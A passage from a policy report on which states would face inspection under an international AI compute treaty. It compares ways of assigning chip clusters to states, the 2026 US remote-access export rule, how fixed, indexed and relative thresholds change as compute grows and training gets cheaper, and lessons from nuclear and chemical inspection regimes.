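Assigning the 132 regions to the countries that host them puts 33 countries on the list, with only 48 of the regions in the United States and China. Assigning them to the provider's home country gives those two countries 126 regions. The other six belong to companies from Switzerland, Germany and France, so the list shrinks to at most five countries. It shrinks to two if regions are assigned to the chip vendor's home country. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the Oxford work, reports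 that American companies supply over 95% of AI accelerators and that only the United States and China have domestic suppliers.

Some of this shrinkage comes from the choice of providers. All nine are American, Chinese or European, so no other country could have appeared on the provider list. Companies outside the census, such as India's Yotta and South Korea's Naver, would keep their states on an owner list at a low enough threshold.

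An earlier census shows which countries depend on the United States and which on China. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) counted 526 availability zones belonging to the six largest American and Chinese providers in October 2023. The count included zones without AI chips. Of the 316 zones outside the United States and mainland China, spread across 37 economies, American companies owned 219. Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Taiwan hosted only American zones, while Malaysia and Thailand hosted only Chinese ones.

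Trade and security each explain part of this pattern. Countries that import more from the United States host more American cloud infrastructure. Countries that had been in a militarised dispute with one of the two powers since 1990 were much less likely to host its providers, even after the researchers allowed for trade. Taiwan, for example, imports far more from China than from the United States but has no Chinese zones. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors conclude that host governments have a real choice, because they can block foreign investment on their own territory.

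That conclusion shows a weakness in an owner rule. A government could host any number of chips and still stay off the list of inspected states by inviting foreign companies to build the clusters.

For individual clusters, an owner rule shortens the list less than one would expect from the cloud figures. Seven states have a known cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents. The United States and China would certainly stay on an owner list. Germany and Switzerland probably would too, because their machines are publicly owned. The European Union paid for part of Germany's JUPITER, however, so a treaty would need a provision on joint ownership. Norway's chips belong to NexGen Cloud, a British company, so the United Kingdom would replace Norway. Whether Armenia and Malaysia stay would depend on who owns the chips there. Reassigning the largest cluster in each of the seven states gives a list of five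 to seven states.

Assigning each cluster to its owner's state can put states that host few chips above a threshold. The largest known cluster in the Netherlands has about 440 H100-equivalents, but the Dutch company Nebius has about 8,000 in Finland, enough to put the Netherlands above a threshold of 1,000.

State backing doesn't guarantee a domestic provider either. CNAS finds that foreign companies, overwhelmingly American, are involved across more than 170 projects that governments present as "sovereign" AI.

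A user rule would produce a different list again. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports and that high-income countries bought 84% of those American exports in 2023. At a low threshold, a user rule would therefore assign American-owned chips to the rich countries whose companies rent them. The list would include few states besides the United States and China at a high threshold, because hardly anyone else rents or owns enough chips for the largest training runs.

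### How far American and Chinese law reaches

An owner rule would build on powers that the US and Chinese governments already have. The CLOUD Act of 2018 can compel a US company to disclose data it holds in any country, and Lehdonvirta et al. add that Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can have the same effect. Huynh (2026) explains in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* that China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad.

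Richardson and colleagues estimated how much computing power these laws could reach. For each project in their dataset, they recorded the operator (the company that runs the data center or provides the cloud service). They weighted the projects by investment, as a rough proxy for computing power.

| Operators | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
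| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

By investment, American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. These results can depend on the sample, since Norway had only American zones in the cloud census.

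Richardson and colleagues then add the share of the world's capacity inside the United States (54%) to the American-operated share of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

So American law could reach about 76% of the world's data center capacity, or 80% if the AI figure of 56% replaces the 48%. The 54% is a poor estimate for AI because it covers large data centers of every kind, and AI chips are more concentrated in the United States. Customs records suggest that about 72% of AI computing power went to the United States and 10% to China. If American law also reaches 56% of the remaining 18%, but none of China's share, it covers 82% in total, which is close to the published figure despite the different inputs. Assigning clusters by operator on this basis would leave about 8% of the world's AI computing power to all states other than the United States and China combined.

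However, the operator data probably omit a good deal of Chinese investment, and more than a third of the investment they include has no identified operator. In India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, the researchers found over $10 billion of projects for which they could identify no American or Chinese operator.

The laws also fall short of what an inspection regime needs, because they let a government demand data from a company but don't entitle its officials to enter a building in another country and count chips. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host states, as it already does over data under the CLOUD Act. Companies also don't always comply. A cloud provider with sites in dozens of countries doesn't depend on any single location, so it is harder for any one government to coerce.

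### A campus in Abu Dhabi and a data center in Malaysia

The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, the large campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it under the plan that the companies announced in May 2025. The table compares it with Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia, assuming that a Chinese developer rents chips at those sites.

| Rule | Abu Dhabi campus | Malaysian sites |
|---|---|---|
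| Territory | United Arab Emirates | Malaysia |
| Owner of the chips | United Arab Emirates, if G42 owns them | Singapore |
| Operator | United States | Singapore |
| User | United States for OpenAI's share | China |

The choice of rule for the Abu Dhabi campus decides whether the Emirates is an inspected state. A territorial rule would put the Emirates above 10,000 H100-equivalents, while a rule based on the operator would count the campus toward the United States, which is already on every list. Either rule would pose only modest practical difficulty because the two governments are cooperating. The Decoder reports that the Emirates excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. In Saudi Arabia, where both American and Chinese companies operate data centers, the operator rule would make the United States responsible for some sites and China for others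 nearby.

The Malaysian case is harder because the three rules point to three states with different interests. Malaysia can admit inspectors but may not know who the tenant is. Singapore can demand Megaspeed's customer list but has no authority over a building in Malaysia. China can question the developer but would be answering for chips that were never on its territory. Huynh describes Malaysia's willingness to host both Amazon and Alibaba as a deliberate hedge. Hosting both gives Malaysia an alternative if either the United States or China threatens to cut off access, but it also exposes sites in Malaysia to the laws of both.

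A Chinese firm can also own chips in Malaysia through a local subsidiary. Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether Chinese AI companies had used such subsidiaries to acquire advanced Nvidia chips without American licences. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance in May 2026 that applied its licence requirement to any buyer whose ultimate parent is based in China, wherever the buyer is. A treaty with an owner rule would need similar wording, because if it went by the country of registration, a company could choose which state was responsible by choosing where to register a subsidiary.

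### The American rule of November 2026

For years, American export controls did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. BIS gave this guidance in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in a third country even if it could not have imported them.

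BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of that gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the site will supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies are based, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

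Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP. An H100 scores 15,824 TPP, so about 760 of them, or 95 servers of eight, would reach the threshold, as would about 330 B200s. The threshold applies to the computing power these customers can use, so a site with 50,000 H100s that rents them only 500 stays below it.

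Data centers that share work over a network count together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a large order among several buildings. If a Chinese customer arrives after the chips do, the owner or operator must get a licence before supplying that customer with more than the threshold. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. On the assumption in the table, Megaspeed would need a licence if its Chinese tenant used more than about 760 H100s.

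The user's nationality decides whether this part of the rule applies, but the user has no duty under it. The exporter, owner or operator must investigate its customers, including their indirect owners, and apply for the licence. The United States can demand this of a Singaporean company in Malaysia because the chips contain American technology, even when a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own servers. US legal power here in effect rests on what the Oxford analysis calls the chip-vendor level.

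Another part of the rule depends on location. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. Two identical servers in the same Malaysian data centre can therefore face different rules if only one has an American owner.

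The rule shows treaty drafters that a government can write a threshold by user, with a number and a method for adding up linked sites. It is too new for anyone to know whether data centers can reliably identify the company behind each customer. An international inspectorate would also lack Washington's main sanction, stopping chip sales.

### Sharing the duties

No single state can do everything that an inspection requires, so a treaty could divide the work according to what each can deliver.

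| Duty | State best placed to perform it |
|---|---|
| Admit inspectors and protect them | Host |
| Report chips that arrive or leave | Host |
| Make the company keep records of customers and chip use | Owner's or operator's home state |
| Declare a large training run and explain it | User's home state |
| Stop a forbidden run | Host, by cutting the power; operator's home state, by ordering the company to close the account |

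If states shared duties for a cluster and it counted toward both the host state and the owner's state, Megaspeed's chips would appear twice in any sum of national totals. Singapore, whose largest known cluster at home has about 1,000 H100-equivalents, could also cross a threshold of 10,000 because of a cluster in Malaysia. It would be simpler to count each cluster once, toward the host state, and require the other states to assist. The estimates by location would then still hold, and the states of owners and users would have obligations without being added to the list of states above the threshold.

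The host would still answer for a site it doesn't run. It can reasonably guarantee its own conduct: that inspectors get in within a fixed time, that no chips leave without notice, and that it will cut the power if the inspectorate finds a forbidden run. It can also make the operator's licence conditional on keeping usage logs and reporting any new tenant above a set size. It can't honestly guarantee what a foreign tenant is training. If a treaty required that guarantee, the host would either refuse to sign or make a worthless promise.

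American policy is already moving toward guarantees of this kind. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended a programme for trusted foreign buyers to include data centers, so that approval applies to a particular buyer instead of a whole country. The November rule also puts pressure on governments, because a country that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the export control system. "Tolerates" is a sensible standard for a treaty too, since it would hold Malaysia responsible for ignoring a violation it knew about but not for failing to read a tenant's code.

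## How the list changes as computing power grows and training gets cheaper

Malaysia's largest known AI site held about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and about 280,000 by January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Malaysia would therefore have crossed a threshold of 100,000 during that period. As the stock of chips grows, more states pass any fixed threshold, and which ones do depends on where new sites are built. Better training methods also let smaller clusters produce the same models, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

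Epoch AI's dated estimates show how quickly single sites can grow:

| Host state | Site | Earlier estimate (H100-equivalents) | Latest estimate | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya | 34,000 (December 2024) | 280,000 (April 2026) | 490,000 (October 2026) |
| China | Alibaba Zhangbei | 66,000 (September 2025) | 130,000 (January 2026) | None given |
| Indonesia | Oracle Batam | 40,000 (May 2025) | 84,000 (May 2026) | None given |
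| Portugal | Start Campus Sines | 0 (October 2024) | 32,000 (April 2026) | 470,000 (September 2027) |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE | 0 (June 2025) | 0 (November 2025) | 250,000 (December 2026); 2 million (January 2028) |

These sites raise the documented minimum from seven states to nine at a threshold of 10,000, by adding Indonesia and Portugal. At 100,000, the minimum rises from one to three, because China and Malaysia join the United States. These estimates could be far off, particularly for the Malaysian and Indonesian sites, where Epoch AI lists no user. Indonesia would fall below 10,000 only if its estimate were eight times too high, but an error of 30% could put China below 100,000.

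### A fixed threshold and a growing stock

The world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, slower than the average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter also slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

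If a state's holdings grow at a constant rate, the time it takes to reach a threshold is:

years = ln(threshold ÷ holdings) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

A state at a tenth of the threshold, growing at the world rate of 2.6 times a year, would cross it in ln(10) ÷ ln(2.6) = 2.30 ÷ 0.96 = 2.4 years, or about 29 months. At the older rate of 3.3 times a year, it would take 23 months. A state already at half the threshold would cross it in about nine months at the 2.6 rate.

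The formula fits recent history poorly. In September 2025, nine states had a largest known cluster between 3,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. If these clusters had grown at the world rate, all nine states would have passed 10,000 by December 2026. None of them has a documented cluster that large, although six had one planned and some of those may have opened without public confirmation. Armenia and Portugal went from no listed cluster to one of more than 10,000 in a single step. A country's largest cluster grows in jumps because a single purchase can be larger than everything the country had before.

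The world growth rate also mostly reflects growth in the United States, where about 72% of the computing power ends up. Other countries can grow more slowly for years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, long among the leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal shares of AI supercomputing by 2025.

How the list changes depends heavily on how quickly a country can connect new sites to power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) compares ten countries and estimates that going from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the Emirates and 24 in the United States. Most of the others take two to three years, and Germany is slowest. In its financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $543 million over its life, while doubling the site's electricity price costs $441 million.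 Companies therefore have a strong reason to build where permits and grid connections come fastest, even if power is expensive there.

The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories" in June 2025, but a year later nobody had started building one. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by that December.

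These lead times give an estimator some warning. A state with no large site under construction is unlikely to pass 10,000 within a year, unless a company fills an existing hall. But a state could pass a threshold of 16 without warning, because a university can install three servers in a room it already has.

H100-equivalents also understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold over the year in which computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running models depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, which H100-equivalents leave out because they count only 8-bit operations. If drafters wanted to limit the running of models as well as training, they would need a different table of chip ratings. Under that table, a state whose capacity grew 4.6-fold a year would go from a tenth of the threshold to the threshold in 18 months.

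All of these rates reflect conditions without an agreement. A ban on large training runs would remove one reason to buy chips, so growth might slow after an agreement is signed, though companies would still want chips to serve their customers.

### What cheaper training does to the threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues assume the FLOP needed for a given capability fall threefold each year, and conclude that the size of cluster inspectors must watch falls just as fast. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same rate. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

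The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. A newer study by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, puts the central estimate at about sixfold. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, then related capability to training computation:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more computation, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the training recipe stayed the same and only the amount of computation changed. The average k was 0.168. The estimated b for the most capable models of each period rose by 0.297 a year. The FLOP needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 5.9.

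That estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama generations give savings of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold a year, and the full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold result but found no good reason to exclude it. They also assume the same rate at every scale, although it may be higher at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. If so, the sixfold figure would be too high for limits as low as those in Scher and colleagues' draft. Threefold is well within the range, so the new study doesn't rule it out.

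Over three years, the difference between threefold and sixfold becomes large:

| Threshold in December 2026 | Same capability in December 2029, threefold fall a year | Same capability, sixfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 370 | 46 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 37 | 5 |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 0.6 | 0.07 |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP model with a run below 10^22 FLOP, for which the draft requires no permission. The cost falls even faster, because a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. By the end of 2029, matching a model that costs a million dollars to train today would cost about $17,000 at the threefold rate, or $2,100 at the sixfold rate.

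The number of states above the threshold depends on both how far the threshold falls and how much their computing power grows. If every state's largest cluster grew 2.6-fold a year, it would be 17.6 times as large after three years. A threshold of 370 H100-equivalents in 2029 would then cover the states that have at least 21 now. The table starts from a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The lower figure in each range counts states with a documented cluster, and the upper figure interpolates between the rough upper estimates for 2026.

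| Rule | Threshold in December 2029 | States, if clusters stay as they are | States, if every largest cluster grows 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10,000 | 9 to 20 | 28 to about 47 |
| Falls threefold a year | 370 | 32 to about 54 | 32 to about 117 |
| Falls sixfold a year | 46 | 32 to about 96 | Any state with three H100s today |

Because computing power grows unevenly across states, the last column is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Even if no one added any chips, holding the capability constant would at least triple the length of the documented list.

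Scher and colleagues want to avoid this by restricting research into better algorithms. They warn that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong and might be impossible. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate. A threshold that falls on a schedule would not allow for an invention like that, so their draft depends on the research ban at least as much as on the threshold. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. That argument would become weaker if AI systems did more of the research.

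### Where the new sites will be

Xie and colleagues project that the American share of AI data center capacity will rise from 67% in 2024 to 73% in 2030. Ten countries would then hold 93% of the world's 48.5 gigawatts. China would have 2.5 gigawatts and the United Kingdom 1.4.

Capacity could thus become more concentrated while more states pass a threshold. The rest of the world would nearly triple its capacity, from 4.6 to 13.2 gigawatts, even as its share shrank. Electricity use by AI data centers would grow very unevenly, rising 28-fold in the United Kingdom, 9.7-fold in India and 8.1-fold in Malaysia, but by only 67% in the Netherlands and 58% in Singapore.

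*Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, predicts a far larger total, rising from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 in 2031. The Tsinghua total is probably too low because it includes only disclosed expansion plans, and few companies announce their sites four years ahead. *Compute Forecast* extrapolates from past growth and the supply of chipmaking machines, so its total could be too high if growth slows sooner than it assumes.

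The two forecasts mostly agree about the United States, whose share Europe 2031 puts at a little under 70%. They disagree about China, whose share is 15% in Europe 2031 and about 5% in the Tsinghua projection. The Federal Reserve (2026) also ranks the United States first in planned investment and China second, ahead of Europe.

For a list of states, the individual projects matter more than the shares. Europe 2031 finds gigawatt-scale plans in Brazil, Canada, France, India, Portugal, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the Emirates, and plans for more than 500 megawatts in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania and the United Kingdom. At 1 kilowatt per H100, 500 megawatts would support 500,000 H100s. If companies built all of these projects, at least 17 states would have a site above 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2031, compared with three today. Many will be late or never open, so 17 is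 a count of candidates.

Government spending will affect the list more at lower thresholds. Across the 185 "sovereign AI" projects that CNAS tracks, governments announced more infrastructure spending in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. But ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed funding, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two thirds. Elsewhere, the totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars.

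At $31,000 per H100, $300 million would buy fewer than 10,000 chips even if all of it were spent on chips, with nothing for buildings or power. Most of these programmes could therefore take a state past 1,000 H100-equivalents, but not past 10,000. The University of Cape Town's new shared computing centre has a grant of about $4.2 million, enough for at most 135 H100s. That would put South Africa securely above a threshold of 16 and perhaps above 100. Abu Dhabi's government cloud already runs more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If they are B200s, they equal at least 9,200 H100s, so the Emirates may have passed 10,000 even without its Stargate campus.

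The list of states with large training runs will also grow. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 government-backed projects training models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. One is A.X K1, a model from South Korea's SK Telecom that uses 33 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 2 × 10^24 FLOP for that training run, so South Korea is now definitely above 10^24. SK Telecom trained the model on up to 1,536 of its own H200s, which also puts the country clearly above a possession threshold of 1,000.

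### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is the easiest to understand and verify. The list of states that cross it grows as states buy chips, but the threshold gradually fails to cover smaller clusters that better algorithms have made more capable.

Drafters who index the threshold have to choose which quantity it follows, and the obvious candidates would move it in opposite directions. If it rose with the world's stock of chips, a threshold of 10,000 would become about 176,000 in three years. This would keep the inspectors' workload manageable, because the list would stay roughly the same length if states grew together. If the threshold instead followed algorithmic efficiency, it would fall to 370 or 46, which would keep the same models under inspection.

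An automatic index also needs a rate that the parties accept. They might be able to agree on one for the stock of chips, since Epoch AI's growth estimates range only from 2.6 to 3.3 times a year. Even so, after three years the higher estimate would give a threshold about twice as high as the lower one. Agreement on a rate for efficiency looks hopeless at present. Three years of indexing would leave the threshold unchanged at the low end of Ho and colleagues' range and divide it by 125,000 at the high end.

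A relative threshold is a share of the computing power of the world's largest cluster, like the 1% cutoff in Epoch AI's older inventory. The largest site's computing power has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so a relative threshold rises even faster than one indexed to the total stock of computing power.

In September 2025 the largest site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so a 1% rule would have set the threshold at 3,000 and covered 16 states with documented clusters. Colossus 2 in Memphis was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026, which would raise the threshold to 11,000. The list would then have eight states: Armenia, China, Germany, Indonesia, Malaysia, Norway, Portugal and the United States. Ten states would have left the list because the threshold rose, even if they kept all their chips.

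A 10% rule would have odder results. Huawei's Horinger site would be exempt, with 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. Alibaba's Zhangbei site would be just above the threshold if Colossus 2 had 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and just below it if Colossus 2 had 1.4 million. Whether China is on the list could therefore depend on an uncertain estimate of an American site's size.

A relative threshold rises as the leaders advance, so it makes sense if the danger comes from whoever is furthest ahead. It is a poor choice if the danger begins at some absolute level of capability, as Scher and colleagues believe, because more exempt clusters would reach that level each year.

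Someone must also have the authority to change the threshold. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China decide on lasting changes, because an agreement that needs the consent of only a few parties can respond quickly. Both countries are above every single-cluster threshold up to 100,000, so lowering the threshold would add other states to the list without changing the status of either country. A schedule written into the treaty would let each government see roughly when it would join the list, but the schedule could not respond to an unexpected advance. A fixed threshold with a yearly review is probably the most workable compromise, if the reviewers can also act between reviews.

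Under any of these designs, a government could keep its holdings just below the threshold. Counting state totals makes this less attractive, because a state with four sites of 9,000 chips each would have to give up 26,000 chips to bring its total down to 10,000. Totals also tend to grow more steadily than the largest cluster, so it is easier to predict when a state will cross the threshold.

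## What nuclear and chemical inspections show about thresholds and fairness

Nuclear inspectors have applied written quantity thresholds since the 1970s, and chemical inspectors since 1997. Their rules formally cover nearly every state but lead to far more inspections in some states than in others, as an AI threshold would.

### Small quantities of nuclear material

A state's status under the NPT determines whether it must accept safeguards, but how closely the IAEA inspects it depends partly on how much nuclear material it holds. A state with very little can conclude a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed duties in its safeguards agreement. The limits on how much such a state can hold come from paragraph 37 of the IAEA's model agreement, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*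 (2024). They include 1 kilogram of the most sensitive material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium.

A formula determines how much enriched uranium counts toward the one-kilogram limit. At 20% enrichment or more, inspectors multiply the uranium's weight by its enrichment, so 2 kilograms at 50% count as 1 kilogram. Below 20%, they multiply the weight by five times the square of the enrichment. Reactor fuel at 4% therefore counts for 5 × 0.04² = 0.008 of its weight, so a state can hold 125 kilograms of it within the limit. The formula puts uranium of different enrichments on one scale, as H100-equivalents do for different chips, but it has needed no update in fifty years.

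The original protocol of 1974 had a serious flaw, because it suspended both the state's initial report of its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to inspect. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) points out that the IAEA therefore could not verify that a state qualified. The agency accepted the state's word unless other information cast doubt on it.

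In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided that the protocol's original text was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. States with the revised protocol must submit an initial report, admit inspectors and give early notice of any plan to build a nuclear facility. A state that has a facility, or has decided to build one, can't use the protocol.

The board could not impose the new text, because each state had to agree to it separately. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original at the end of June 2025, together just over half of the 191 states with safeguards agreements. The IAEA no longer draws conclusions about whether states with the original text are complying. In June 2026, the European Union was still urging the remaining states to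 change, in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Saudi Arabia gave up its original protocol only in 2024, when it was already building a research reactor.

An AI treaty could easily repeat the mistake of 1974. If states below 10,000 H100-equivalents did not have to report and inspectors had no right to check, each government would decide for itself whether it was below the threshold. Drafters should require at least one declaration from every state and give inspectors the right to verify it. These provisions should be in the original treaty, because fixing the same gap in the nuclear rules has taken more than twenty years.

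### Chemical plants by the tonne

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by danger and gives each group its own threshold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections. The table shows the yearly quantities in the convention's Verification Annex and typical numbers of declared sites and states over the past decade, rounded.

| Group | Example | Declare above | Inspect above | Declared sites | States |
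|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams, for research or medical use | Same | Under 30 | Over 20 |
| Schedule 2, most precursors | Thiodiglycol, for dyes or mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | About 500 for all of Schedule 2 | About 35 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, for plastics or as a poison gas | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | About 400 | About 35 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Over 4,000 | About 80 |

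Schedule 2 also has lower thresholds for its few toxic chemicals. In the last group, plants making chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine must declare production above 30 tonnes, because many nerve agents contain those elements.

The threshold for inspection is higher than the threshold for declaration, and fewer than half of the declared Schedule 2 sites make or use enough to qualify for routine inspection. The OPCW still knows where the others are, so it already has a record of a plant that expands from 9 tonnes to 11 and becomes subject to inspection.

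The convention also makes it hard to avoid inspection by briefly dipping below a threshold. A Schedule 2 plant remains inspectable if it exceeded the limit in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to exceed it in the next one. An AI treaty with the same rule would keep a state subject to inspection for three years after it dismantled its last large cluster.

States declare both past and planned activity every year, as OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) sets out. Declarations of planned activity would be particularly useful for AI, because a single new cluster can take a country from zero to above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even notice of large chip orders would give inspectors months to prepare.

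### Reactors and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 uses possession for a different purpose, to determine which states must ratify it before it can enter into force. It names 44 states, all of which were members of the Conference on Disarmament, took part in its 1996 session, and appeared in the IAEA's tables of countries with power or research reactors. The negotiators wanted the treaty to bind no state until every state with the technical basis for a bomb had ratified it.

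The list is fixed, so it has become outdated. The United Arab Emirates and Belarus now run power reactors but are missing from it, and Norway is still listed although it has closed its last reactor. The list also never included Lithuania, which had two very large reactors in 1996, because Lithuania was not a member of the conference.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty years because it lacks ratification by nine states, any one of which could have blocked it alone. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

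A similar clause in an AI treaty would let any state above the inspection threshold block the treaty from entering into force. At least nine states could do so with a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and at least 36 with a threshold of 16. Drafters who want a low threshold should therefore keep it out of the entry-into-force clause. They could instead require ratification by the United States and China, without which the treaty would achieve little, and by some number of other states.

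### The workload at each threshold

In 2023 the IAEA carried out 3,136 verifications at 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations, which took 14,302 days in the field. Its safeguards department had 848 staff and €190 million, including €28 million in voluntary contributions, according to IAEA figures. A core group of over 275 inspectors does the visits. That is about five sites per inspector, 2.3 visits per site and €139,000 per site each year.

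The OPCW does much less inspection per site. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that it has about 100 inspectors and planned 200 industry inspections in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, inspectors would visit each of the about 5,000 declared sites once every 25 years on average, though they go to the more dangerous plants far more often.

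The AI rows below show the earlier cluster counts (21 above 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 120 above 1,000 and about 3,600 above 16) multiplied by five to ten. This assumes that the clusters missing from Epoch AI's table have a similar mix of sizes.

| | Sites | Visits a year at the nuclear rate | Inspectors at the nuclear rate | Visits a year at the chemical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (2023) | 1,367 | 3,136 | Over 275 | n/a |
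| Chemical (2025) | About 5,000 | n/a | n/a | 200 |
| AI, above 10,000 | 105 to 210 | 240 to 480 | 21 to 42 | 4 to 8 |
| AI, above 1,000 | 600 to 1,200 | 1,400 to 2,800 | 120 to 240 | 24 to 48 |
| AI, above 16 | 18,000 to 36,000 | 41,000 to 83,000 | 3,600 to 7,200 | 720 to 1,440 |

The number of AI sites in each row has probably more than doubled since September 2025. Even so, an inspectorate for clusters above 10,000 would be smaller than the nuclear one. At the IAEA's cost per site, inspecting the 2025 sites above that threshold would have cost €15 million to €29 million a year, compared with €2.5 billion to €5 billion for a threshold of 16.

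The low-threshold figure is too high in one respect, because counting chips in a server cupboard takes an hour or two, while visiting a nuclear plant takes days. Moving small clusters into larger facilities, as Scher and colleagues propose, would also reduce the number of sites, though some of the travel savings would be spent on cameras and people to watch them.

Inspecting AI sites at the same rate as chemical sites would be affordable at any threshold, but it would rarely catch a quick violation. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes 117 days on 100 H100s. If inspectors visit a random 4% of sites each year, the chance that they visit a given site during those 117 days is about 1.3%.

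Remote monitoring narrows the gap. In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 field verifications, slightly fewer than in 2023, but it acquired over 2,800 satellite images, up from 1,768 in 2023, and kept nearly 1,400 cameras running. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the 2025 numbers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also propose putting remote monitoring first for AI. Inspectors would rely mainly on power, trade and cloud data, and would visit the largest sites and those with anomalies.

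Hiring inspectors may be harder than paying for their travel. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put nuclear and chemical inspectors' salaries at $80,000 to $130,000, and those of senior engineers working on leading AI models at $500,000 to $3 million. A technician can learn to identify and count chips, so a possession trigger requires fewer such engineers than a training-run trigger, which requires people who can read a developer's code and notice what is missing.

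### Who would call a threshold fair

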